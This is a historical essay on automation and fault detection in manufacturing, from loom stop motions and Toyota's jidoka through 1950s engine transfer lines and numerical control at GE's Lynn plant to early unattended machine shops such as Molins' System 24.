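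Fully automatic lathes cost too much for the small number of vehicles Toyota was making. Instead, the plant added simple cams to its existing machines to feed the work or tool, and small electrical switches to shut the machines off. A machinist could start one machine and go to the next without waiting for the cut to finish.

Toyota calls this principle jidoka, which Lean Enterprise Institute's *Toyoda, Sakichi (1867-1930)* translates as "automation with human intelligence." The company traces the idea to Sakichi's looms, but says the cam feeds and switches came from observations in the United States. It is unclear how many of these early switches detected faults. A switch that turns off a lathe at the end of a cut saves the machinist from waiting, but doesn't detect a tool that chipped halfway through.

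A machinist with several machines also has to know which one has stopped. Toyota came to use a signal called an andon, usually a lamp or lighted board that shows where someone needs help. The andon reduces the time a stopped machine stands idle, though it doesn't detect any more faults. In the first section's example, where the operator made hourly rounds, an average of 60 parts were lost per stop. If the operator responded to a lamp within two minutes, the loss would be at most four parts.

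Machinists who ran several machines no longer had time to sharpen their own cutting tools, so in November 1951 Toyota gave that work to a central department. Sharpening had given the balance-lathe attendants at Waltham practice at a setter's work. Toyota's machinists lost that practice, though they may have learned more about running different kinds of machine.

### Faults without a detector

A stop motion makes a fault easy to notice by stopping the machine. A broken warp thread is hard to see among 1,800 others, but anyone can see that a loom has stopped, so the worker can respond to stops instead of watching for breaks. Ohno could apply the same idea to lathes. Machine shops that later ran through the night used sensors for the same purpose.

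But a stop motion catches only the faults that someone foresaw and built a detector for. A drop wire doesn't detect an oil stain or yarn of the wrong thickness, because the thread still holds the wire up. The fork on Draper's first bobbin changer responded only after the weft had run out, so the loom could leave a thin place in the cloth. The company could design a fix only after someone had noticed these thin places. For customers who wanted perfect cloth, it then added a feeler that checked the bobbin inside the shuttle and triggered a change before the bobbin was empty.

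The detector can also fail. If lint holds up a drop wire after its thread breaks, the loom keeps running, and a weaver who has come to rely on the stops may take longer to notice than one who never had them. The test scenarios at StrongDM, the software company in the first section, have a similar limit. They can catch defects only in the behavior they cover, so a customer or an engineer would have to find any others.

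Thread breaks were common and their causes well known, so a detector that caught only them could still prevent a lot of damage, as long as the owner kept inspecting for other faults.

### Workload, pay and the cost of stopping

A stop motion reduces the need for watching, but someone still has to mend the thread. Frances Perkins, the US labor secretary from 1933 to 1945, thought the remaining work was light. In an oral history at Columbia University, she described a weaver with twenty looms who had a broken thread only once every fifteen minutes and otherwise walked back and forth checking the looms.

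The work would have been much harder with nineteenth-century yarn. Bessen estimates that a warp thread broke about once every 6,000 picks and took a minute to fix. With twenty looms each running at 160 picks a minute, a thread would break roughly every two minutes, and the weaver would spend 32 minutes of each hour mending. A weaver's workload therefore depends on how often the looms stop as well as how many there are.

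According to Draper, some mills ignored this. Around 1903 they fitted warp stop motions and longer bobbins to ordinary looms and assigned each weaver more looms. The stop motions did not reduce the number of warp breaks, and the longer bobbins made the weft break more often. Good weavers could handle more than eight looms, but the mills pushed average ones to do the same. Draper, whose company sold the competing Northrop loom, says the resulting resentment helped cause "the most noted strike in cotton mill annals."

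Pay was the other grievance. Perkins said that weavers thought of each loom as producing a certain amount of cloth, and felt cheated when their wages did not rise with the number of looms. In Lowell, for example, the Lawrence Company had cut its piece rate by January 1843 to 28% below that of early 1842. A weaver who went from two looms to three, at the original speed, would make 50% more cloth for 8% more pay. While the looms were still running 15% slower, she would have earned about 8% less than before. A brief walkout by Lowell weavers over a pay cut in 1834 had failed, and the workforce accepted the stretch-out in 1842.

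Stops also reduce the employer's output. A stopped loom loses only its own output, so twenty looms can each stop often without much harm. On an assembly line, one stop can hold up everybody. If a line finishes a car every two minutes, a ten-minute stop means five fewer cars, even if the fault was a single loose bolt. The stop is still worthwhile if the same fault would otherwise go into every car until an inspector at the end of the line found it. But a supervisor whose bosses count only the day's output has a reason to discourage stops, and workers who expect a reprimand may let a fault pass even with a cord or button within reach.

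## Transfer lines in the engine plants of the 1950s

A transfer line links machine tools in a row and passes each part automatically from one station to the next, so one broken drill in a 1950s engine plant could stop dozens of machines. According to *Automation, Transfer Machinery, and Mass Production in the U.S. Automobile Industry* (2000), car makers first tried such lines in the 1920s and 1930s. The lines came to dominate American engine plants in the 1940s and 1950s, as firms invested heavily to meet demand left unmet during the war.

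Ford's Cleveland Engine Plant 1, which opened in 1951, became one of the standard examples. Its design owed a lot to the Automation Department that Delmar Harder, Ford's head of manufacturing, set up in April 1947 to find cheap ways of moving parts between machines. *The Rise of The Machines, 1947* (GilPress, 2013) quotes the historian David Hounshell on Harder's rule that each device had to cost less than $3,000, slightly more than a worker's annual wages, and pay for itself within a year. In practice, this meant each device had to eliminate at least one worker's job.

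### How the line machines a block

The fullest description of such a line comes from a later plant. Taylor (1979), in *Automotive Manufacturing Assessment System*, studied Ford's engine works in Windsor, Ontario, which he calls similar to Cleveland. Ford had re-equipped the Windsor plant in 1965, so some details may not apply to the 1950s. The engine block, a heavy iron casting, goes through these steps:

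1. Machines mill and broach the rough casting, cutting flat surfaces that later machines use to position it.
2. The transfer mechanism moves the blocks forward, and clamps hold each one in place.
3. Tool heads advance from both sides and cut. One head can carry as many as 17 drills or other tools.
4. The heads withdraw, the clamps release, and the blocks move on to the next stations.
5. After a run of drilling, a probe enters the holes to check for broken tools, and compressed air blows out the chips.
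6. Later machines cut the screw threads, wash the block, fit the bearing caps and finish the most precise holes.

At 65 blocks an hour, each station has about 55 seconds per block, including the time to move and clamp it. Some cuts take longer, so engineers divide them among several stations. The main oil hole, for example, runs the full length of the block. A 24-station machine drills it in stages from both ends, starting at station 7 and finishing at station 19. The machine uses about 136 tools in each cycle.

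### Reported figures and publicity

The best-known labor figure came from Walter Reuther, president of the CIO, a federation of unions. Time's *Automation* reports that he told Congress in 1955 about an engine-block line where 41 workers did a job that had once taken 117. That is a 65% reduction, but it is unclear whether the 41 included the people who sharpened tools and repaired the machines. Reuther was also campaigning for the government to plan for job losses, so he had a reason to choose a striking case.

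Reuther also spoke of plants that could machine a block in 15 minutes. That figure can only be the time a block spent moving through the machines. Windsor had about 18 stores of partly finished blocks along its block line, and if each held an hour's work, a block would spend most of a day waiting.

Other claims were looser. *Another Industrial Revolution Predicted By American Labour*, a 1956 newspaper article, reported that "only a handful of men" made 5,500 blocks a day at Ford's River Rouge plant. At Windsor's later rate, that output would take three or four block lines running around the clock. The caption to a picture of the Cleveland plant in *The "electric brain" which directs the automated lines*, from Nevins and Hill, credits an "electric brain" with directing the machining of blocks and cylinder heads. The device was probably a control panel that kept the machines in sequence, like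 the one Taylor describes at Windsor.

### Why a linked line stops so often

Suppose a line has 40 stations, each available 99% of the time, and any stoppage halts the whole line. If the stoppages are independent, then:

line availability = 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67

The owner has bought 40 nearly perfect machines and gets two-thirds of their output.

This formula allows a station to break down while the line is already stopped for another one. Drills mostly break while they are cutting, so it may be more realistic to count only running time. If each stoppage lasts five minutes, a station with 99% availability runs for 495 minutes between stoppages, or about one stoppage per shift. A line of 40 such stations stops after every 12.4 minutes of running, on average, so it runs 12.4/17.4, or 71%, of the time.

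Windsor's main machining and assembly areas produced 65 to 70 units an hour, which Taylor puts at about 55% of the theoretical maximum. He attributes the shortfall to unscheduled maintenance, uneven flow of work between operations, and labor and learning problems. Because the 55% reflects more than breakdowns, it can't be compared directly with the 67% or 71%.

### Four remedies

The first remedy was to divide the line into sections and keep a buffer of part-finished blocks between them. When one section stops, the next can work from the buffer while the previous one adds to its own. If the buffers never run empty or fill up, the line as a whole can produce at the rate of its least reliable section:

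| Sections | Stations in each | Share of full output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 67% |
| 2 | 20 | 82% |
| 4 | 10 | 90% |
| 8 | 5 | 95% |

Real buffers are smaller than that, so the gain is smaller too. Supervisors at Windsor liked to have an hour's production in each buffer, but engine blocks take up a lot of floor space.

Buffers can also delay the detection of faults. Suppose a drill in one section makes a hole too shallow, and nobody notices until a tool in the next section hits the bottom. With an hour's stock between the two sections, about 65 more blocks may have the same fault by then. Without buffers, someone would have noticed within minutes, though the line would also have stopped more often.

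The second remedy was to change tools before they failed. Nobody could watch 136 drills, but a counter could record how many cycles each had made and signal when it was due for replacement. Ford replaced all the bits on a typical 24-station line at Windsor at least once a shift, or about every 520 blocks. Taylor gives typical bit lives of 2,000 to 5,000 operations. If he means the life between sharpenings, Ford was removing drills with roughly three-quarters or more of that life left, but he may mean the total over several sharpenings.

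Replacing a drill before it wears out makes sense when stopping the line costs more than the drill. If 136 tools each needed a separate one-minute stop during an eight-hour shift, the line would lose 136 minutes. Workers can change them together in one planned stop while the next section works from its buffer of parts. They can also set each drill to the right length in its holder beforehand, so changing it takes only seconds. The American Precision Museum's *Ralph E. Cross* credits the Cross Company, a machine builder, with developing preset tools, tool control systems and lines divided into sections.

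The third remedy was gauging. The Joint Committee on the Economic Report's *Automation and Technological Change* (1955) describes sensors that pass measurements back to an earlier part of the machine, which then corrects for tool wear. Even in the 1970s, people still did some of the checking at Windsor. About once an hour, someone pulled a cylinder head off the line and used a fixture with dial gauges to check every hole and surface from the preceding operation. They checked more often after a tool change, since a new tool could introduce a new error.

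The probes responded much faster. If a drill broke at station 7 and the next probe was at station 11, the damaged block would reach the probe after four more cycles, or about four minutes. With only the hourly check, the same break could affect up to 65 blocks. But a probe that entered a hole freely showed only that the hole was clear. The hole could still be slightly too wide or in the wrong place, so the plant also needed the slower gauges.

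Finally, a lighted panel helped workers find the fault. At Windsor, the panel showed a diagram of the line with numbered lights for the active stations. Alarms and sensors could also shut the line down automatically. In the 40-station example, if a panel cut two minutes of searching from each five-minute stoppage, the line would run 80% of the time instead of 71%, even though it broke down just as often per hour of running.

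None of these remedies made it easier to change the product. When Ford redesigned a small part of the valve mechanism, Windsor had to change eight bolt holes in each cylinder head. The work included new drills, tool heads, machine bases, probes and gauges. Taylor says such a minor change typically costs $2 million to $3 million. In the 1950s, car makers competing to offer more powerful engines had found that transfer machines could not handle even minor design changes, and late in the decade they began to build lines from interchangeable units. Henry Ford II later told the Detroit Free Press that none of the company's stamping plants was as automated as when Ford built it, because a wider range of cars had ended long production runs.

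### Bright's study of 13 plants

Many people in the 1950s expected automation to require more skilled workers. James Bright of Harvard Business School investigated this in *Automation and Management* and a *Harvard Business Review* article, "Does Automation Raise Skill Requirements?", both published in 1958. He had already argued in *Myths and Fallacies of Automation* (1957) that there was no such thing as an automatic factory, only degrees of automation.

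Bright studied 13 plants that were considered highly automated for their time. He followed the product through each plant, rated each step's mechanization from 1 to 17, and plotted the results in a chart called a mechanization profile. The profiles were uneven because a highly automatic machine might stand next to one that a worker still loaded by hand. He also drew on interviews, mostly with managers, to judge what the jobs required.

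He then considered how an operator's contribution changed from level to level, including effort, dexterity, education, experience, responsibility and decision-making:

| Levels | What controls the work | What happens to the operator's skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | The worker, using bare hands, hand tools or hand-controlled power tools | Rises |
| 5–8 | The machine, following a fixed cycle or program | Mixed: less dexterity, more responsibility |
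| 9–11 | The machine also measures the work and signals or records the result | Mostly falls |
| 12–17 | The machine adjusts its own action, and at the top level anticipates what is needed | Falls further, in some respects to almost nothing |

A plain drilling station on a transfer line would be at about level 5 or 6, and a probe that stops the line would be several levels higher. The rise and fall in required skill makes sense for a drilling job. A worker who moves from a hand drill to a power drill has to learn about speeds, feeds and setup. Once the machine repeats a fixed cycle, the worker needs less dexterity but must still notice a dull drill. A machine that checks the hole and stops itself takes over much of that monitoring too. Bright concluded that automation had more often reduced the skill operators needed than raised it.

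### Setters and maintenance workers

People usually cited maintenance as the counterexample, because somebody had to repair the new motors, hydraulics and controls. Bright found that some maintenance workers, especially electricians, did need more skill, but the increase was smaller and less widespread than many people assumed. A plant might need a few people who understood complicated controls, while most mechanics kept doing familiar work.

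At Windsor, the setter's job had been divided between engineers and workers called tool chasers. The engineers specified each drill's shape, speed, feed and length, which took considerable technical knowledge. The tool chasers kept boards along the line stocked with sharpened drills and checked their length with gauges. One gauge set the length at 6.077 inches, so the chaser did not have to decide how far the drill should stick out. Killingsworth (1962), in *Industrial Relations and Automation*, considers it more common for jobs to be divided this way than to disappear completely. Automation often removes part of several jobs, and the employer can combine what remains into new ones.

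This division is one reason to be careful with Bright's curve, which describes operators. Suppose that 10 of Reuther's 117 workers had been skilled, and that 12 of the remaining 41 were. The skilled share would have risen from 9% to 29%, even if every operator's job had become simpler. A manager who said that the workforce was more skilled and an operator who said that the work took less skill could then both be right.

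Another objection is that Bright's scale measures machines, and one operator may look after machines at several levels. His measure of skill also combines things as different as responsibility and dexterity, so the result depends on how much weight each gets. A person who can halt an expensive line with one mistake has more responsibility than a drill-press operator, but may not need to know more. Managers' accounts can miss knowledge that workers use without describing it. The work may also take much more skill when a machine fails than on an ordinary day, which is close to Bainbridge's later argument about process plants.

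I expect the finding that operators' skill fell to hold up best for routine running, where the reason for the fall is clear. The evidence for a general law is weaker, because Bright's thirteen advanced plants were not a representative sample and later researchers rarely tested his curve directly. Of the studies on technology and skill that Spenner reviewed in 1988, only one included any measure of technology. Bright's work still became influential in the later deskilling debate, partly through Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital*.

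### What watching felt like

For *Toward the Automatic Factory* (1957), Charles Walker followed and questioned the crews of a new pipe mill in Lorain, Ohio, which US Steel had started up in 1949. According to a review by Chester (1958), in *Has the Machine Outstripped Us?*, nine men there made four times as much pipe as 25 men had made before, or about eleven times as much per man. Another account puts the old crew at 20, which would make it about nine times as much per man.

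The mill was only partly automatic. The nine men stood at separate points along it, controlled the flow of pipe, and had to stay alert for hitches and breakdowns. In interviews over three years, they said that the old mill had sent them home physically exhausted, while the strain of the new one was nervous. They had to keep watching, and one man's lapse could hold up the whole mill, whereas the weaver Frances Perkins described strolling among twenty looms could wait for one to stop.

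Over time the crew adapted, becoming a close group who worked smoothly together. One man remarked that they spent more time with each other than with their families. They also complained that management had gained much more than they had. Chester, writing in a socialist journal, thought Walker was too concerned with helping managers introduce machines without resistance, but he valued the interviews. The interviews are good evidence that watching could be hard work. Whether the men missed more hitches as they tired is a separate question, which psychologists were already studying in the laboratory.

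## Numerical control and the machinist's skill

A transfer line makes sense only if a factory needs the same part for years, which isn't true of most metal parts. *Programmable Automation Technologies*, a chapter of a 1984 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, estimates that only 20% of the metal parts made in the United States were mass-produced. Another 75% were made in batches of perhaps a few dozen to a few hundred, although M. E. Merchant, who popularized that figure, no longer knew where it came from.

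To make a batch of parts, a machinist usually set up a general-purpose lathe or milling machine and controlled the cuts by hand. Numerical control (NC) replaced this manual control with coded instructions, stored first on tape and later in a computer (computer numerical control, or CNC). Making a new part then required a new tape, but not new cams or a rebuilt production line.

### From the drawing to the motors

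Noble (1979), in *Social Choice in Machine Design*, traces the information from the blueprint to the machine. In outline:

1. A programmer turns the blueprint into geometry, such as lines, arcs and the points where they meet.
2. The programmer chooses the tools, speeds and feeds, and works out the path each tool must follow, along as many as five axes.
3. A person or a computer breaks the path into hundreds or thousands of moves and punches them into a tape as a numerical code.
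4. A control unit at the machine reads the tape and turns each move into electrical signals.
5. Servo motors drive the slides that carry the tool and the work. A sensor measures each slide's position, and the motor keeps correcting until the slide is in the right place.

Suppose each electrical pulse moves a slide by half a thousandth of an inch. For a straight cut that runs 3 inches along one axis and 4 inches along another, the control sends 6,000 pulses to one motor and 8,000 to the other over the same period. Curves take more work because the programmer has to approximate them with short straight lines, and a wing panel has many curves, few of them circular. Even a quarter-circle with a radius of 5 inches needs 40 lines to stay within a thousandth of an inch of the true curve.

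The servo motors correct the position of the slides without checking the metal, so if a drill snaps, the machine moves the stump along the correct path. The program is also written for a particular size of tool. With a half-inch milling cutter, the center of the tool must stay a quarter of an inch outside the finished surface. If someone fits a cutter that sharpening has reduced to 0.49 inches, each side of the part comes out 0.005 inches too thick without setting off an alarm.

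### The Air Force creates a market

John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades in Michigan, used a computer to calculate where to drill holes along a curved template. Workers then filed between the holes to make the curve. Parsons wanted to use the calculated numbers to position the tool directly, and in 1949 he persuaded the Air Force to pay to develop the idea. He hired the Servomechanisms Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which had experience with gunfire control. MIT later obtained its own Air Force contract and took over the project.

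*Forces of Production* (Noble, 2011), first published in 1984, describes the MIT laboratory's public demonstration of a tape-controlled milling machine in September 1952. Over three days, 215 people from 130 companies came to see it. The machine had taken nearly twelve person-years of engineering and almost a third of a million dollars. Albert Thomas, an inventor with a rival system, wrote to Business Week to ask why MIT needed 250 electronic tubes and 175 relays when he needed nine tubes.

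Industry was slow to invest in NC. By 1953 only one company, the machine-tool builder Giddings and Lewis, had put its own money into it. The Air Force had planned to buy tracer machines, which copy a physical pattern, but in 1955 it switched to NC machines, although the only complete one was still in the MIT laboratory. It then paid to buy, install and maintain more than 100 of them in its suppliers' factories. Noble estimates that the military spent at least $62 million on NC between 1949 and 1959.

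British developers had no comparable customer. According to Hamilton's (1997) thesis on British control technology, firms in Britain started four NC projects in the mid-1950s and abandoned them all when the expected market did not appear.

The Air Force also backed a programming language called APT, for Automatically Programmed Tools. It could describe five-axis work, but it needed a very large computer and, at first, professional mathematicians. Several aircraft companies already had simpler languages that suited them, and staff at their plants resisted switching to APT until senior managers insisted. The mathematics APT required would have kept most machinists out of programming even if every manager had wanted to include them.

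### Recording the machinist

In 1946 and 1947 General Electric (GE), the machine-tool builder Gisholt and a few smaller firms developed another way to make a tape, called record-playback. A machinist made the first part by hand while the equipment recorded the machine's movements on magnetic tape. Playing the tape back made the machine repeat them.

Noble compares NC to the Jacquard loom, whose cards someone punched from a drawing, and record-playback to a piano that reproduces a pianist's performance. With record-playback, the machinist could correct mistakes while making the first part, without knowing a programming language. It could hold a tolerance of a thousandth of an inch, as NC could.

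The recording could include only what a machinist was able to do, which ruled out the most complicated aircraft parts. As with NC, the machine also made the same movements even if the next casting was harder or the tool was duller. Most designers of both systems assumed that an unskilled operator could load the machine and the tape would control the rest.

GE never really marketed its record-playback system. Prospective buyers who saw it showed little interest, and one told the engineers, "Give us something that will do what we say, not what we do." Record-playback for machine tools largely disappeared.

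A version of this method survived in robots. *Programmable Automation Technologies* found that guiding a robot through its task was still the most common way to program one in 1984. At Emhart's shoe-machinery plant in Beverly, Massachusetts, a welder moved a robot to the start and end of each weld and pressed a button to record the positions. The robot then repeated the welds on each new frame. It had no sensors for finding the joint, so if a frame was half an inch out of place, the robot would leave a useless blob of metal beside the joint.

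### Braverman and Noble on control

Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) used NC as a main example of deskilling. A machinist with a blueprint plans the cut and makes it. NC lets an employer divide that job among a programmer, a tape preparer and an operator who minds the machine. Braverman thought a machinist could learn to do the programming, and that employers split up the job because hiring separately for each part was cheaper.

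Noble argues that managers chose NC over record-playback partly because it moved control from the shop floor to the office. An engineer who had worked on both systems at GE told him that machinists controlled speeds, feeds and output under record-playback, while management controlled them under NC. GE had started its automation project soon after the 1946 strike, in which machinists played a leading part.

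In Connecticut, Noble asked two shop managers why their operators didn't write programs. They replied that operators would have to know how to set feeds and speeds. Noble pointed out that operators probably set them on ordinary machines. The managers then said that operators couldn't understand the programming language, and he answered that operators often read the tapes to anticipate mistakes. The managers agreed, and one finally admitted that management didn't want operators to program.

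These interviews are good evidence that some managers wanted control, but it is harder to tell how much that affected the choice of technology. Noble himself gives other reasons. Record-playback couldn't meet the Air Force's requirements for four- and five-axis work, NC was expected to save more on templates and fixtures, and the subsidies went to NC. Any of these might have been enough to persuade an aircraft company to choose NC. The Air Force's files on the project no longer exist, so its motives are hard to check.

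The technical argument was much weaker for small shops that made simpler parts. Record-playback might have suited them well, but they never had the chance to buy it.

### What the operators at Lynn still did

Noble's most detailed case is GE's aircraft-engine plant in Lynn, Massachusetts. GE paid operators of NC lathes two grades less than operators of conventional lathes, although the two groups often did the same work. About 600 people walked out for a week in October 1964. After a 28-day strike early the next year, the NC operators won the higher grade.

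The union argued that the job still took skill because the tape could not deal with everything. Operators measured parts during the cycle and corrected for tool wear and uneven castings. They used the override, a control that changes the programmed speed or feed, to get a good finish. If the tool was removing too much metal, they could stop the machine. In *Where Is Automation in Manufacturing Headed?*, an opinion piece about factories generally, Ketelboeter (1981) adds that a worker may notice a strange vibration or a tool that has dulled sooner than expected.

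New tapes needed particular attention. Noble puts the chance of an error in a new program for a new part at over 90%. That is plausible for a long program even if the programmer is careful. If each of a program's 500 instructions has a 1-in-200 chance of being wrong, the program has about a 92% chance of containing at least one mistake.

Managers at Lynn suspected operators of using the overrides to hold back production, and sometimes they were right. One engineer drew up a plan to lock the controls, but GE did not carry it out. Supervisors pressed for more output, and some operators responded by doing only what the job formally required. They stopped cleaning lint from the tape readers and no longer helped diagnose faults. Some would not prevent a "smash-up," in which the machine drives the tool into something it should not hit. The scrap rate rose sharply, although Noble gives no figure.

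Detection delay does not capture this problem, because an operator might see a crash coming and let it happen. The delay would then be zero, but the damage would be the same as if nobody had been there.

GE made matters worse by judging machine use on "tape time," the share of working time in which the tape controlled the machine, with a target of 80%. Suppose a part takes 40 minutes on tape and 10 minutes of other work, and one part in five is scrap. An operator who spends five extra minutes measuring and adjusting might prevent all the scrap, but tape time would fall from 80% to about 73%. Another operator could raise it to about 83% by running the tape slowly, so that it takes 50 minutes.

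| Operator's approach | Tape time | Minutes per good part |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the tape without intervening | 80% | 62.5 |
| Stops to measure and adjust, preventing scrap | 73% | 55 |
| Runs the tape slowly, with no less scrap | 83% | 75 |

The measure ranks operators in reverse order of productivity. Operators at Lynn learned to exploit it. For example, they could stretch a 20-minute job to an hour and a half by running a roughing cycle during a finishing operation.

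### The Pilot Program, 1968–1975

By 1968 the Lynn engine plant had 52 NC machines, which had cost more than $5 million, and the NC area had become a bottleneck. A group of managers concluded that part of the problem was the way GE had designed the operators' jobs. That fall they started the Pilot Program with seven lathes, 21 operators and three lead operators.

The operators had no foreman and chose their own lunch breaks. Shifts overlapped by 18 minutes so that one crew could tell the next about problems. GE paid the operators a 10% bonus and gave them a part in correcting tapes, diagnosing faults, repairing fixtures and inspecting parts, some of which they had already done informally. In 1970 GE also let them do most of the area's scheduling and paperwork, and in 1971 it extended the program to about 60 people.

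Noble reports that output and machine use improved soon after the 1970 change. But people at the time disagreed about the results:

| Date | Source of the assessment | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| March 1969 | Interviews with managers | Some saw higher output and better quality, while others saw neither |
| 1970 | Program manager's figures | Net saving of $190,000 |
| June 1972 | Visiting General Motors executive | Less scrap and rework, but no firm baseline to prove a saving |
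| July 1972 | GE's Lynn management | No significant fall in labor cost and no gain in machine use or quality |
| March 1974 | A manager in the program | Cost of $800,000 a year for slight benefits |

These assessments are hard to choose between because GE had not kept proper records of conditions at the start, and the plant later switched to new engine parts. The operators also got more money and more responsibility at the same time, so even a clear improvement might not have shown which one mattered. Management was still using tape time as its measure, which could miss the benefit of stopping a machine to prevent scrap.

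A 101-day strike that began in September 1969 was a cruder test. Supervisors ran the machines, and when the operators came back they found a quarter of a million dollars' worth of parts to rework. This suggests that a tape and a general knowledge of the plant were not enough to make good engine parts, though it doesn't prove that the program worked, because the supervisors lacked practice.

The union wanted a permanent pay rate and wanted the program extended to conventional machines. GE's headquarters worried about the cost and about giving management's responsibilities to hourly workers. In 1974 the company announced it would withdraw, then agreed to a further trial with foremen and fixed lunch periods restored. It ended the program in April 1975 and phased out the bonuses by 1979.

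As the program was ending, an operator told a foreman that a fault in a tape might ruin the parts. The foreman told him to work around it and cut them anyway. Noble doesn't say how those parts turned out, but he reports that scrap rose sharply again during this period.

Noble concludes that GE knowingly gave up profitable production to keep control. Headquarters did worry about management's authority, as a 1971 memorandum shows, but in the same memorandum it also questioned whether GE was paying too much. His conclusion depends on the program having been profitable, and nobody had measured that well enough to know.

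### Later evidence on skill

The Society for the History of Technology describes the reception of *Forces of Production* as "distinctly polarized." One criticism was that aerospace was an unusual place to study NC. In letters to the New York Review of Books, Kuttner and Fallows both objected to the book's account of deskilling. Kuttner, the president of a tool-and-die firm in Michigan, wrote that aerospace-style bureaucracies had fewer than 10% of NC installations. Based on experience in his trade rather than a survey, he thought NC did the opposite of deskilling in the job shops he regarded as typical.

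In 1987 Maryellen Kelley surveyed production managers at about a thousand US metalworking plants, and in 1990 she published an analysis of who programmed their machines. In some plants operators never wrote programs, in others they did so routinely, and in many they shared the work with programmers or engineers. Small plants were more likely to let operators program. Kelley's results don't support the idea that NC has to take programming away from machinists, but they show that some employers organized the work much as Braverman described. Because the answers came from managers, they may have missed programming that operators did informally.

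During the Lynn dispute, a union researcher asked several other unions about wages on automated equipment. Rates had stayed the same in some places and fallen in others. The outcome seemed to depend on the local union's bargaining power, so a lower wage is poor evidence that a job needs less skill.

Broader research on automation also moved away from a general theory of deskilling. Adler (1987), in *Automation and skill*, reviewed successive schools of thought and found that recent studies tended to see automation as upgrading skills, contrary to the later part of Bright's skill curve. Adler and Borys (1989), in *Automation and Skill*, then reviewed the NC research and divided it into three generations. Adler's definition of skill had widened to include responsibility, so part of the disagreement is about what counts as skill.

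Studies of whole economies give some support to upgrading. Adler's *Capitalizing on New Manufacturing Technologies* (1991) cites a 1988 review by Spenner, who judged that work had probably become somewhat more complex since the Second World War. But an average across all occupations is weak evidence about machinists.

In 1984, the Office of Technology Assessment listed cumbersome programming languages among the obstacles to programmable automation. Computers at the machine gradually made it easier for operators to edit programs, which weakened the technical case for a separate programming office. Employers still had to decide whether to let operators make those edits.

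In *How the Yankees Lost Their Know-how*, Seymour Melman made an economic argument for letting operators deal with faults themselves, including mistakes in the program. He argued that once machines become very expensive, keeping them productive matters more than getting the most manual work out of each operator. He wanted operators to understand the machine and have the discretion to act when something went wrong.

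### Letting operators fix the faults

In a 1990 field study, Toby Wall and colleagues in Britain tested this argument more directly by following computer-controlled assembly machines before and after a change in the operators' jobs. Operators had called specialists when a machine went wrong. After training, they dealt with many of the faults themselves. Downtime fell on the machines that had frequent problems but improved little on the reliable ones. Operators also reported more satisfaction with the work and less pressure.

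That difference makes sense, because a machine that rarely stops gives an operator few chances to save time. The study's comparison over time is also more informative than the arguments about Lynn, where nobody had a good starting measurement. But the study covered only one workplace, and it can't fully separate the effects of training and authority because the operators received both.

Operators could have reduced downtime in two ways:

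downtime = number of stoppages × average length of a stoppage

If a machine stops ten times a week for 12 minutes each time, it loses two hours. Halving the repair time or preventing half the stoppages saves an hour. Paul Jackson and Wall later analyzed the 1990 data and found evidence mainly of prevention, as the machines stopped less often.

In 1992 Wall and two colleagues reported a second study, of a robot line where operators had begun handling more of the faults themselves. Downtime fell at first because operators could respond without waiting for a specialist, then fell further as faults became less common, which suggests that the operators were learning what caused them. The researchers had not planned the change as an experiment, so something else at the plant could have contributed.

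The distinction matters if a firm wants to run its machines unattended, because quick repair helps only while an operator is there to do it. If the operator finds out why a part keeps jamming and fixes the cause, the machine also stops less often after everyone has gone home.

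## Machine shops that ran through the night

A shop that wanted to cut metal overnight had to prevent most stoppages and give its machines a way to recover from the rest. A British maker of cigarette machinery was one of the first firms to try.

### System 24

Molins, in London, built about 30 kinds of machine for making and packing cigarettes, each with 1,000 to 3,000 components. Most components were small, and Molins made them in batches. Its engineer Theo Williamson designed a group of machine tools to produce them around the clock and called it System 24. The Science Museum Group's *Twin spindle milling machine* calls System 24 the first flexible manufacturing system (FMS), a group of computer-controlled machine tools with automatic handling that can make many different parts.

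*D.T.N. Williamson* (McGeough, 2025) describes the plan to run the machines through a 16-hour night with nobody loading them. During the eight-hour day shift, workers would clamp aluminum blanks to pallets, and a conveyor would store the pallets in a rack. A computer would send pallets to each machine in pairs, and magnetic tapes would control the cutting.

Each machine would use about four pairs of pallets an hour, so it needed 64 pairs for the night. Its section of the rack held 72, enough for 18 hours. But running unattended at night depended on the day shift, which had to prepare all 96 pairs that the machine would use in 24 hours, or one every five minutes. For six machines, that meant one pair every 50 seconds. A display at each loading station counted down the time allowed for the job.

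If something went wrong, the machine would send a fault signal and stop. Once someone had fixed the problem, the computer would resume the program at the right place. Automatic inspection machines would also suspend the work if a part was the wrong size. The plan allowed for breakdowns taking up to 5% of the time, and McGeough mentions maintenance staff on the two night shifts, so "unattended" probably meant that there were no operators, not that the building was empty.

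In June 1968 the government announced a £585,000 order for seven of the machine tools. According to Hansard (1968), the official record of Parliament, a minister expected them to be installed early in 1969 and fully operational 12 months later. He said the system pointed toward "the fully-automated machine shops of the future."

System 24 never reached regular production at Molins. Scott (1987) reports in *Craft skills in flexible manufacturing systems* that it ran only as a demonstration, and blames a shortage of money and computers that were too weak. McGeough puts more of the blame on management. New directors doubted the project, the owners wanted a healthy balance sheet before selling shares, and work largely stopped while Williamson was in the hospital in late 1969. IBM withdrew from a plan to install a system in Minnesota, but later took delivery of one, completed in 1972.

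Williamson insisted that the software was sound and the required precision was achievable. McGeough says the project was then six to eight months from completion, which was close to the government's original timetable. But neither side's case was ever properly tested, because a demonstration can't show how a system performs over months of worn tools and blocked conveyors.

### What ran in Japan

Scott reports that Japan and some other countries used targeted state aid in the 1970s to develop automated batch production. In the mid-1970s, Britain's Department of Industry also began funding research on machine tools that would need much less attention. It soon found these plans too ambitious for most British firms and turned to smaller projects.

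Japanese firms began installing flexible manufacturing systems in the early 1970s, according to *FMS in Use* (Tchijov, 1989), a study of 799 systems in 26 countries. It is hard to tell how much of the growth in installations came from subsidies.

By 1986 at least one large plant was running unattended for part of every week. Robert Kemelhor, an engineer at Johns Hopkins University, visited Yamazaki Mazak's Minokamo factory that February. The factory used about 60 computer-controlled machines and 30 robots to make machine tools. Kemelhor reports in *Manufacturing Automation in Japan* that one operator staffed the computer room on the first and second shifts, and that nobody worked the third shift or Sundays. If each shift lasted eight hours, the machines ran alone for 72 of the week's 168 hours.

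The factory still employed about 300 people, 60 of them engineers. Kemelhor gives downtime as less than 3%, a figure that probably came from his hosts. He also visited a Seiko clock factory where automatic lathes ran day and night, seven days a week, though a few people changed tools and checked the machines. Continuous production and unattended production are easy to confuse in accounts of this period.

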